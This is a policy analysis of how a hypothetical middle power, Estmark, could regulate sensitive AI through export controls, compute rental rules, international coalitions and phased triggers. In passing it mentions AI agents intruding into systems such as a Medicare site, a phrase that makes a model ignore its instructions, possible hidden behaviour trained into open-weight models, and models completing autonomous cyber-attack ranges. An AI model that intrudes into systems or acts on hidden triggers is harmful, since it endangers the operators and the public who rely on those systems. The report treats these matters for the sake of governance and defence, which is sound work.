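It misses ordinary models used in dangerous settings, since a model that cannot hack anything can still lead an engineer to switch off the wrong line. The definitions can also leave out specialised models such as ESM3, which biologists use to design proteins. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3 could lower the barriers to developing biological weapons, yet the EU cannot currently classify it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The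 paper attributes this to ambiguities in the AI Act and the narrow reading in the European Commission's guidelines. Without that classification, the developer has no duty under the Act to restrict who gets access.

A developer can also keep a model just under a compute threshold, or submit it for testing without the tools that customers will later attach. If the developer publishes the weights, users can retrain the model to drop its refusals after it passes the tests. Officials may also misjudge how unusual a capability is, as Anthropic says the Commerce Department did with Claude Fable 5.

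The United States briefly had a capability test in its export rules. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models that were dual-use (had both civilian and military uses). The control ended when the Commerce Department rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American chip controls now depend mainly on the amount of computing power, where the chips are and who owns the customer.

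### Who supplies or controls it

A government can also draw the line by the supplier's nationality, or by who has the power to stop a system, change it or read its data. This test covers sudden withdrawal, hidden instructions and foreign demands for data, which the other tests largely leave out. It misses faults in domestic products and damage by friendly suppliers. The agent that entered the Medicare site, for example, came from a company in an allied country.

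Ownership is easy to hide. Aivres, another American partner of Nvidia, is a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on a US trade blacklist. Korea JoongAng Daily, citing the New York Times, reports that about $3 billion worth of Aivres servers went to data centres in South-East Asia, where Singaporean cloud companies rented out computing power to Chinese firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance. A software company in Estmark could hide a supplier more simply, by downloading a Chinese model and selling it under its own name.

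The supplier of an open-weight model does not control the copies that others run. If an Estmark shop runs a Chinese model on its own server, the shop decides when to stop it and keeps the customers' messages. The model's origin still matters because the developer may have trained in behaviour that the shop cannot detect. The shop also depends on the developer for the next version, which may not be open-weight. Alibaba already offers its most advanced models only as a paid service, as Ko notes in *Jensen Huang scandal shakes Southeast Asia’s data centers*.

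Officials can draw the line more narrowly by combining two tests. A bipartisan American bill of 25 September would bar the federal government from installing Chinese-made optical transceivers in sensitive government systems, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out* (2026). These parts send data through fibre-optic cables in AI data centres. The ban would apply only to Chinese-made parts in sensitive systems, so a supermarket could still buy them.

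### Small yard, high fence

The Biden administration described its controls on technology exports to China as a "small yard, high fence." The yard is a short list of technologies that the government protects, and the fence is the strict rules around them. Trade in everything else stays open.

Kim Sung-han, a former South Korean national security adviser, applied the idea to AI at a round table in November 2026. The Korea Times' *Korea must navigate US-China AI rivalry with strategic clarity* reports that he wants Korea to separate consumer AI from technologies used for national security. Korea could cooperate with China on all but the most advanced AI, which could be used for military purposes or to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. The president's office would first agree the scope of this cooperation with the White House, so that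 Korean companies did not break American export controls.

Price is the main argument for restricting Chinese models only in a small set of sensitive uses. Lee Jun-seok, a member of the National Assembly, told the same meeting that Chinese models are far cheaper to run and will probably dominate the consumer market. He doubted that Washington would share its best technology with any ally, just as it sells the F-16 fighter abroad but not the F-22. Korea would then pay more for American chatbots and still not get the best ones. In February, a state agency's report had already advised Korea to join the American-centred supply chain but use Chinese research selectively in non-critical commercial areas, according to ZDNet Korea.

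The consultation with Washington is harder to judge. Companies would lose less if they knew American intentions in advance, since the Fable order arrived without warning and the November rule reversed earlier official advice. Kim is probably right to aim for the White House, because BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. But consultation gives the United States a say in how much Korea treats as security-sensitive, and much consumer AI needs no American permission, since a Korean shop that downloads a Chinese model normally exports nothing American. Export controls become relevant when a Korean company gives a Chinese partner access to American chips or controlled technology.

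Seoul could therefore negotiate with Washington about chips and joint development, and only inform it about chatbots. That would also reduce the risk of a quarrel with Beijing. At the round table, former presidential adviser Lim Jong-in warned that China could retaliate as it did over THAAD, an American missile defence system.

A more basic problem with Kim's distinction is that "consumer AI" describes a product, and the same model can be used in many products. A Korean company could use one downloaded model to answer customers' questions and to sort drone footage. Officials could separate the two uses only if they knew what each copy was being used for.

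### Where civilian law stops

Many lawmakers separate defence from civilian AI by excluding defence uses from the general law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* shows that the EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation is involved. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so a private contractor working for an army can benefit from it.

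According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, the exclusion rests partly on the EU treaty, which leaves responsibility for national security with each member state. Lawmakers also considered public international law a more suitable framework for military AI.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion, so a system sold for both military and civilian purposes stays under the Act, as the same recital explains. But the armed forces can still use it for excluded purposes without following the Act's rules, which leaves a gap when one model serves both military and civilian users.

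Suppose Estmark copies the EU clause, and its domestic developer sells the same model to hospitals and to the army. Army engineers retrain their copy on classified data and discover that a certain phrase makes it ignore its instructions. The hospitals' copies have the same flaw, because it was in the original. The army has no duty under the Act to tell the civilian regulator, and may well classify the discovery. The army may also miss the regulator's warnings if nobody passes them on.

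Estmark could keep the exclusion and still close most of this gap by requiring the defence ministry to report flaws in shared models to a few cleared staff at the testing body within, say, five days. Those staff could then warn the hospitals without revealing how the army found the flaw or what it uses the model for.

The boundary of the national security exclusion is also uncertain. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law and that officials will struggle to distinguish national security from public security. Police who use face recognition to look for a terrorist suspect could plausibly describe the work as either, but the Act exempts only national security work. Until a court settles such cases, an agency that wants to avoid the rules will often be the first to decide how its work is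 classified.

Similar exclusions appear across the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, and outsiders often cannot tell whether rules on military AI are secret or do not exist. South Korea's act also excludes defence and national security, and CSIS found no clear legal basis for military AI elsewhere in Korean law.

### Renting computing power across a border

Export controls have traditionally applied when goods or technical documents cross a border, but a company that rents chips in another country's data centre can train a model without moving anything. In *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*, ChangHee Kim found that in early 2026 neither American nor South Korean law regulated access to computing power, or the total amount a customer used, in its own right.

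American rules centred on the "release" of controlled technology, which happened when a foreigner could inspect it. Korean law mainly covers active steps such as handing over materials, training people or giving technical guidance. A Korean engineer who repeatedly calls a target-detection function on a US server gains a military capability without receiving any documents, and lawyers could argue either way about whether anyone had exported it. Data protection law is clearer, because European and Korean regulators already treat letting someone abroad view personal data as a transfer.

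ChangHee Kim also objects to counting chips without counting how long they are used. An organisation that uses 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips for two days uses 4,800 chip-hours. One that uses them almost every day for six months uses more than 400,000, enough to train and refine models repeatedly. Kim proposes quotas on total use, records of who has access, and automatic blocks when a customer exceeds a limit, and suggests that the two governments first test quotas in a few high-risk areas, such as military training runs. Kim concedes that computing power is a poor guide to risk where skilled people or good data are scarcer.

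The November rule has made the American half of this analysis out of date. Until then, a data centre in a third country could generally rent chips to a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy them (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). Representative Bill Huizenga argued against this in a House debate in January: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The House passed the bill, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS issued the November rule. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for the whole rule, partly because BIS had supported the bill. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland, 4 December) lists three chip bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill,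 and the Remote Access Security Act is not among them.

The rule still doesn't account for how long chips are rented. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a whole year, about 6.1 million chip-hours, and stay below the licence threshold of roughly 760 H100s. A data centre that rented the company 900 H100s for a week, about 150,000 chip-hours, would need a licence. A customer could also split its work between unconnected data centres, because the rule adds up capacity only at one site or across linked ones.

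Sellers have been stricter than the rule requires. Nvidia said it would refuse buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Some distributors have reportedly refused buyers that rent any computing power to Chinese firms. Korea JoongAng Daily cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another 22%. It also reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI gave up a $150 million data centre lease in Indonesia, and that Zhipu AI may delay its next model. These are early press reports, but they suggest that controls on renting can work even when a foreign company owns the data centre.

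### Five cases

In the table, Estmark's officials apply all four tests to five cases. Their lists of sensitive users and uses cover the armed forces, the intelligence services, power grids and weapons. Their list of sensitive countries of origin matches the American one, which includes China and Russia. They have tested the Chinese model and found no unusual capability in hacking or biology.

| Case | By user | By use | By capability | By supplier or control |
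|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight model in a shop chatbot | Commercial | Commercial | Commercial | Sensitive by origin, commercial by control |
| The same model in grid maintenance | Commercial | Sensitive | Commercial | Sensitive by origin, commercial by control |
| US model that a bank uses to find its own security flaws | Commercial | Commercial | Sensitive | Commercial, but Washington can cut it off |
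| Domestic model adapted for military logistics | Sensitive | Unclear | Commercial | Commercial |
| Foreign client renting domestic chips | Commercial on paper | Unknown | No model to test | Depends on who owns the client |

The tests give different results for the shop chatbot only because of its origin. If the shop runs its own copy, ordinary consumer and data protection law should be enough. If it uses the Chinese developer's online service, the developer would receive customers' messages and could switch the service off. Estmark could reasonably advise shops to run their own copies.

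Using the same model for grid maintenance doesn't change its file or test results, but a wrong answer could now damage a transformer, and a hidden instruction could stay inactive until a crisis. The operator can run the model on an isolated network and have an engineer approve each job, but testing cannot rule out a hidden instruction. Estmark would therefore do better to buy a domestic or allied model for the grid if one performs nearly as well. This approach would consider both the supplier and the use, as the American transceiver bill does.

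The bank wants its model to find holes in software, the capability that worried the Commerce Department in June. Under the tests by user and by use, this is a company checking its own computers, but under the capability test it is a tool that a thief could use equally well. If Estmark delayed the model for testing, the holes in the bank's software would stay open longer while attackers used other tools. It would be better for the developer to check that the customer is a real bank and owns the systems it is testing. The bank should also keep an older model in reserve in case Washington withdraws the new one, and have the developer delete the model's reports, since a list of unfixed flaws is valuable to a thief.

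Officials who first examine a military logistics model might find nothing alarming in a program that plans fuel deliveries. The use test gives no clear answer, because logistics supports fighting but is not a weapon. The user test is the most informative, because the sensitive part is the data. Delivery records show where troops are gathering, and a model retrained on those records might reveal them. The army should therefore keep its version separate from the developer's commercial products. It must also test that version itself, since a law like the EU's would exempt the model from civilian checks.

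In the rental case, Estmark is the supplier, so the worry is about the client instead. The client has not yet trained a model that officials could test or whose use they could verify, so they can learn most by finding out who owns the client. Suppose the state data centre rents 900 H100s to a start-up in Singapore whose parent company is in Shenzhen. Estmark's own law might treat this as an ordinary sale, but the data centre would need an American licence. It could rent the same chips to a Dutch client with Dutch owners without one. National Law Review notes that exporters are expected to keep records of a data centre's checks on who owns its customers, so Estmark could get much of the information it needs by asking for the same records.

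South Korea may face this last case often. The new licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries could send customers to Korean data centres, although an electricity shortage limits how many they can take, according to John Lee's *South Korea's AI hub hopes rise* (2026). BIS has said it may add more countries to the list. If Korean data centres accepted Malaysia's former customers without checking who owned those customers, Korea could face the same requirement.

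## Acting alone, with an ally or in a coalition

Acting alone, a government can check who owns the companies that rent its chips, but it will struggle to test every important model, learn of accidents in foreign laboratories, or make American developers follow its rules. Partners can help with all of this, but they usually want something in return. An ally whose companies develop frontier models can offer access to those models, which makes adopting its standards more attractive. Partners without such companies can make a national regime cheaper to build by sharing the cost of testers and computing power.

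In the autumn of 2026, middle powers could align more closely with Washington, join a group that included neither superpower, or pool money to develop AI of their own. Many were doing more than one.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten belong to Pax Silica, the American supply chain partnership. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, convened the meeting. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full text.

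Most of its substance is in two definitions. Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials, knowledge and means of production that are essential to AI supply chains and that hostile actors could use to gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. The term also covers anything essential to those supply chains whose unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously threaten the signatories' security. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, energy systems, communications networks and digital platforms on which the supply chains depend.

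These definitions are broad enough to cover Estmark's optical coatings for chip-making machines and probably the parameters of a frontier model. The signatories attached no list of products and named no hostile actors, so each government can decide for itself what counts. In *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*, Korea JoongAng Daily cites a source who said the text does not single out China, but reports that the pact is widely viewed as building a bloc without China. The governments signed it days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

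The declaration is not binding. Its signatories "affirm" that protecting these technologies is a shared endeavour, but they set no deadlines or penalties and do not promise to change any law. On enforcement, they only reaffirm the importance of cooperating on their "respective policies", which leaves each country with its own rules. Firmer commitments could come from the five working groups they propose, on pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, hubs for secure supply chains, and AI security and resilience. A country that wanted joint testing could raise it in the AI security group, and one that opposed mandatory testing could argue against it in the pro-innovation group.

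It is too early to know what members will gain. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* suggests judging the agreement by whether it changes partners' access to chips, critical minerals and energy infrastructure. Singapore's experience is discouraging so far. The day after Singapore signed, the US Commerce Department issued the rule under which it needs American licences for advanced chips. In June, South Korea had lost access to Claude Fable 5 along with everyone else, despite being a founding member of Pax Silica.

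Washington expects more from its partners than the declaration requires. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg said the United States must make American-led systems "the global default". The 35 governments that signed the statement at the June Pax Silica summit also committed to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

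The State Department may also want members to stay out of other groups. Brookings describes a draft letter to the 35 governments, which Reuters reported in August. Under the draft, a country that signs the Pax Silica declaration cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The obvious target was the new Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, which Kazakhstan had joined while also belonging to Pax Silica. But the draft does not mention China, so Washington could use the same wording against a purely European or Asian project. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, so for now it is evidence of what some American officials want.

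In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean lists the common criticisms of the partnership: it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. For a country that sells chips or minerals, membership requires little and gives officials regular contact with the people who write American supply chain policy.

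### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a different kind of appeal at the United Nations on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. They made three demands:

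- companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks;
- governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation;
- UN member states should explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

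Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the leaders did not set the thresholds or create the body, and their appeal has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They also addressed their demand for "mandatory" testing to companies without saying who would compel them to comply. South Korea, one of only two jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study with such a law, did not sign the appeal.

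The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Japan also stayed out. The next day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to build a global system for controlling AI, the South Korean daily Seoul Shinmun reported. In the same debate, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered to act as an "honest broker" on global standards. French President Emmanuel Macron proposed that countries pool investment and computing power to build an advanced open model. India has long argued that governance must not make the gap between leaders and followers permanent, and The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) suggests that India preferred to keep its options open.

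Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls the appeal "just a call to action", but also a possible sign that middle powers are building the networks they need. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the appeal on the day of its launch.

France then tried to get a similar commitment from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that it chaired in 2026. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, to set up a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information on incidents. The United States would not join a statement with the other six and asked them to wait for its own assessment, so France published a summary in its own name on 20 October and planned to resume the talks in December, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026).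 An American official told Politico Europe that the proposal was vague and could create unnecessary bureaucracy.

Smaller groups have moved faster, although their commitments are also modest. On 12 November, Britain and Norway agreed to explore cooperation between their AI testing bodies and between their defence AI teams, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway has also made frontier AI safety its priority for 2027, when it will chair Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation (Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026)).

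Within the EU, Finland and Estonia have asked for a joint plan for serious AI incidents and an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Hungary wants a team of evaluators with security clearance and national contact points that developers could alert if they lost control of a model. On 1 December, EU ministers called for a global safety agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Hungary's contact points are the most immediately useful of these ideas, since OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare site to a mailbox for public tip-offs.

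### Countries that signed both

Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the Call. The overlap is larger if one counts every member of Pax Silica, the American partnership, as listed in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Even Norway and Finland, which launched the Call, are members.

| Government | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | The Call, 21 September |
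|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Singapore, UAE | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finland, Germany, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Norway, EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea, UK | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canada | No | No | Yes |

Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign the declaration within days of the first ten signatories. If all three did, five countries would have signed both the declaration and the Call. Sweden would not be one of them because it was not among the Call's first signatories.

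The two documents do not contradict each other, mainly because both are vague. A country can protect its chip technology from theft and also want independent testers to examine new models. Conflicts would arise only when governments put the documents into practice.

Mandatory testing would come first, because Washington could say that a strict national law contradicts the June statement. The EU is the best test so far. Its AI Act binds developers of general-purpose models, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call, yet the EU remains in Pax Silica, though a small country might not get the same tolerance.

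Sharing incident reports could also create security risks. Suppose an AI agent breaks into the computers of a port in Singapore through a flaw that nobody has fixed. Singapore signed the Call for governments to share reports of serious incidents, as did Kenya, South Africa and Türkiye, which did not sign the declaration. Singapore has also agreed with Washington that the signatories should protect ports as critical infrastructure, and a full report would help the next attacker. Singapore could honour both commitments by sending everyone the date, the developer's name and the type of harm at once, and sharing the technical method with only a few cleared officials until the port had repaired the flaw.

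The proposed UN institution is the hardest to reconcile with the American route. Inspectors could verify a developer's claims only by examining its models or computing records, and a UN inspectorate might well employ Chinese staff. American officials would probably see that as exposing sensitive technology, and Trump has already rejected the idea. A government can support both documents today, but it may have to choose if negotiators draft a treaty.

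### Pooling capability

Neither document would give a middle power its own AI model. *Capability club*, written for the European Council on Foreign Relations before India's AI summit in February 2026, proposes that the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea share the costs of developing one. In 2024 the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models, and the rest of the world released 13.

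The club would begin with joint research into new methods, such as AI for robots, which might be cheaper than copying the leading chatbots. Members would then share data centres. The EU would open its planned AI gigafactories, each with up to 100,000 advanced chips, to partners that helped pay for them and let Europeans use the partners' computing power. Finally, members would offer their systems to poorer countries that must now choose between American and Chinese ones.

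ECFR wants to leave common rules until later, because most middle powers care more about innovation and have little interest in regulation. Since then, 20 governments have shown through the Call that they were willing to talk about rules. But Japan and India, ECFR's two examples of reluctant countries, stayed out of it, so a club that needed them would still do better to start with technology.

Brookings calls its alternative modular sovereignty. Members would pool what is too expensive for one country, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, and each would control how its own hospitals, factories and ministries use the results. They would still buy American chips and use Chinese open-weight models where this was safe and cheap. Competing with China on price would fail, because China already accounts for 54% of new industrial robots. Members would instead concentrate on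 power grids, railways, hospitals and similar services, where regulators may reject a Chinese controller at any price.

Members would have to contribute money, technology, data or guaranteed purchases, and would get matching rights to the shared facilities and inventions. They could still work with American or Chinese firms, as long as they did not divert shared assets or weaken the group's security. Large spending decisions would need a supermajority, so no single country could block them.

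The most practical part of the proposal is public purchasing. EU public authorities buy roughly €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, while public funding for the gigafactories is at most €10 billion. If authorities spent 1% of their purchasing budgets on shared AI systems, developers could borrow against €20 billion of orders a year. International and EU procurement rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so governments would have to rely on security exceptions, which suppliers could challenge.

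Brookings suggests Japan's Noetra project as a starting point, but the project would still depend on US chips. Noetra is developing models for robots and factories with investment from 44 companies and organisations, and it plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Washington could slow the project down by restricting chip deliveries.

### What a coalition adds

The case for acting together is strongest where countries would otherwise duplicate each other's work. In the earlier example, Estmark's 24 testers could complete about 26 evaluations a year. If three neighbours hired teams of the same size and tested the same 26 models, the four countries would pay 96 people to do the work of 24. Each could instead send six testers to a joint team and receive the same results. They would first have to agree on what counts as a pass and who may read the reports, and each should keep one or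 two testers at home who could spot a weak evaluation.

Governments that shared reports could also connect small incidents in different countries, such as the intrusions by OpenAI's agents, without waiting for the developer to do it.

A group of countries is also harder for a developer to abandon than a single country. A company might decline to sell in Estmark to avoid one extra test, but it would lose far more by leaving Estmark, Canada, Australia and the EU together. The EU already has binding rules, so smaller partners could get much of this bargaining power by asking developers for the evidence they must prepare for the EU anyway. This combines building with adopting, since the smaller countries would write their own law but use the EU's test. They would gain little if the Commission applied its rules weakly.

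### Slow agreement and outside pressure

A coalition's influence depends on its members agreeing, which often takes a long time. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion goal for AI gigafactories. It opened the tender in July 2026, offering up to €10 billion in public money for up to seven sites and hoping that private investors would add at least €20 billion. The first sites are unlikely to open before mid-2028. Brookings estimates that a serious middle-power effort would cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible public funds amount to tens of billions.

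Much of the delay comes from governments competing over where to build and whose company will lead. France has Mistral, Canada has Cohere, and South Korea is funding several domestic groups, so each has a reason to want its own developer at the centre. European countries overcame this problem with the aircraft maker Airbus, which had its own capital, responsibility for delivery, and customers who placed binding orders. They failed with Gaia-X, a planned European cloud network that had a standards association and many pilot projects, but little money and nobody responsible for a product. Macron's proposed joint open model would need early agreement on who owns the company and who must buy from it.

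No coalition of middle powers currently contains a frontier developer by Schwab and colleagues' definition. Members can share tests and incident reports, but they still depend on models built elsewhere. If developers refuse access, as Anthropic did to the British institute in September, a coalition of four countries may have no more models to test than a single country would. The EU is an exception because it can demand access by law, but even its officials would be dealing with an American company that faced conflicting demands from two governments.

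The superpowers can also put pressure on individual members. Brookings expects that Washington might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use military alliances to discourage participation, or invoke tariff powers on semiconductors. Röttger recommended trade threats, but Brookings warns against using Europe's and Asia's chip machines and memory as weapons, since this would provoke the confrontation that the coalition wants to avoid. It prefers to make the mutual dependence more visible. That may be enough in normal times, but it would not have helped users in June.

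China's pressure falls mainly on countries that side with Washington. China mines around 60% of the world's rare earths and makes 94% of permanent magnets, according to Hindustan Times. Its suspension of some export controls on these materials lasts only until 10 January 2027. Victor Gao of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, has warned that Beijing would tighten the controls if Washington used a scandal at Nvidia to pressure China. A Pax Silica member that buys Chinese magnets could be hurt by such a dispute without taking part in it.

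Before Estmark joins any group, its officials should ask what the other members would do if one of them lost its supplies. The officials' dependence table shows that the state data centre would eventually face a 180-day gap if chip deliveries stopped. A promise from partners to run Estmark's most urgent work on their own machines for those 180 days would help it more than another joint statement. The partners' chips would probably be American too, so Estmark would need to know whether Washington could forbid the arrangement.

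## Moving in phases when agreed indicators are met

Estmark would need months to negotiate such a promise, and its officials cannot know how soon they will need it. Most of the measures they have considered pose the same timing problem. If Estmark demands tests too early, its hospitals and tax office wait for useful models and gain little safety. If it waits until the danger is obvious, it may still be drafting the law when an attack comes.

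Officials can avoid choosing permanently between foreign self-regulation standards and a security-linked regime by agreeing in advance what they will watch and how they will respond. An indicator is an observable measure or event, such as a test result, that a government has agreed to watch. A trigger is the value of an indicator at which the government takes an agreed step. A phase is a stage with its own set of policies, which a country enters or leaves when an indicator reaches a trigger.

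Ministers, companies and opposition parties can more easily accept a threshold before anyone knows which company will cross it. If Estmark published its rule a year ahead, American officials would find it harder to call a new testing duty an attack on one American firm. The main drawback is that nobody can foresee every danger, so the law should still let ministers act in an emergency that the indicators don't cover.

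### How to build the scheme

An indicator is worth tracking only if a different value would lead the government to act differently. Officials should also ask who measures it, how often, and whether a company could improve the number without reducing the danger.

A trigger has to be exact enough that two people reading the same results would agree on whether a model has reached it. "Any model completes a named simulated attack in five of ten runs" is exact enough, but "models become dangerous at hacking" is too vague.

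The measures attached to a trigger should address the problem it reveals. If a tax office loses access to a foreign model, stricter testing of foreign models won't help it and could delay the supplier's return. Parliament also needs to legislate the powers for every phase at the start. Otherwise, meeting a trigger only starts a debate about a bill, and the country gains nothing from having agreed on the trigger early.

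A phased plan has to specify who confirms that an indicator has been met and who orders the next phase. Estmark could give the testing body 14 days to confirm a result, then let the next phase begin 30 days later unless the minister, who keeps the final say, stops it and publishes the reasons.

The condition for relaxing the rules is harder to write, because models don't lose the ability to hack and nobody can recall an open-weight model. If Estmark waited for models to become weaker, it would never relax its rules. It could instead base the condition on how well its defences hold up. For example, it could leave the strictest phase once its testers, using the strongest models available, had failed in two successive quarters to break into a copy of the national grid's network.

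### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy (2026) offers some help in choosing indicators. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, he and his Carnegie Endowment colleagues Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil argue that a middle power's technology strategy should depend on how fast the most capable models improve and on the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the best systems are than free or inexpensive ones.

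They build four scenarios from these variables. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. One or a few companies develop systems that others cannot copy, partly because these companies have learned to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies push to limit who may use the best models. In Tiered Access, progress is slower but the gap is large, and the leaders can still ration their products. In Transform or Die, cheap models keep up with rapid progress, so every economy has to change quickly. In Adopt for Advantage, progress is slow and the gap is small, and countries gain most by using widely available models well.

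The Carnegie researchers concede that the variables influence each other and that the world may move from one scenario to another, but they recommend some measures in all four scenarios. A middle power should look for a supply-chain chokepoint it can control, because this is valuable in almost every future and most valuable where AI threatens its position most. Where the right choice is unclear, it should keep its options open, gather information, and hedge against the most dangerous outcomes. They also warn against waiting for certainty. Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

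A government should therefore start these measures without waiting for a trigger. Estmark's support for its coatings company, its first testers and its spare copy of the hospital records belong in the first phase. Triggers are better suited to measures that would be a mistake in some of the scenarios, such as requiring official approval before a hospital may update a model.

The frontier premium is an awkward indicator because a small gap is both good and bad. If free models are nearly as good as the best American ones, Estmark loses less when Washington cuts it off, but criminals can download the same models.

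### The EU's conditional start date

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed something close to a trigger for the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, with a later date for some systems inside products. Stand-alone high-risk systems include those used in critical infrastructure, employment, education and law enforcement, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Companies needed technical standards and similar aids to show them how to comply, so the Commission wanted to link the start of the duties to the availability of these aids.

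According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the duties would have started after the Commission issued a decision confirming that adequate measures existed to support compliance. They would have applied six months after the decision for stand-alone systems and 12 months after it for certain systems in regulated products. If the Commission issued no decision, they would have started anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

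The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both rejected the condition, as A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) reported when their negotiations began. They kept only the Commission's two latest dates. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* lists medical devices, machinery and lifts among the products with the August 2028 date. Both institutions formally adopted the text in June 2026, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies.

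The most likely reason lawmakers dropped the condition is that companies wanted to know when the rules would start. Under the Commission's plan, a firm selling software that screens job applicants might have had only six months' notice, or might have prepared early for a decision that never came. Dropping the condition gave up only the possibility of an earlier start, because the latest dates would have applied anyway unless the Commission issued a decision before 2 June 2027 for stand-alone systems or 2 August 2027 for products. This explanation is an inference from how the mechanism worked, and some lawmakers may simply have disliked letting the Commission decide when a law begins.

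The Commission's indicator measured whether companies were ready to comply, not how dangerous the systems were, so the mechanism would not have brought the duties forward even if AI-assisted attacks on power grids had doubled in early 2027.

Estmark could still use triggers for its own government's actions, such as testing more models or moving records, because a ministry can respond to a signal within weeks. Companies should get a fixed notice period after the trigger, and their duties should start by a set date even if the trigger never comes. If a duty applies to thousands of firms and the danger is not growing quickly, a calendar date may work better. South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on a fixed date.

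### What British testers have measured

Estmark could measure danger using the published results of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and no defenders try to stop it.

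In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI system to complete the attack, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed it in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed another range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. Anthropic had not launched a new product in between, so a government that checked results only after launches would have missed the improvement.

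The open-weight lag is the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. It gives defenders some time to prepare before attackers can run similar models without safeguards.

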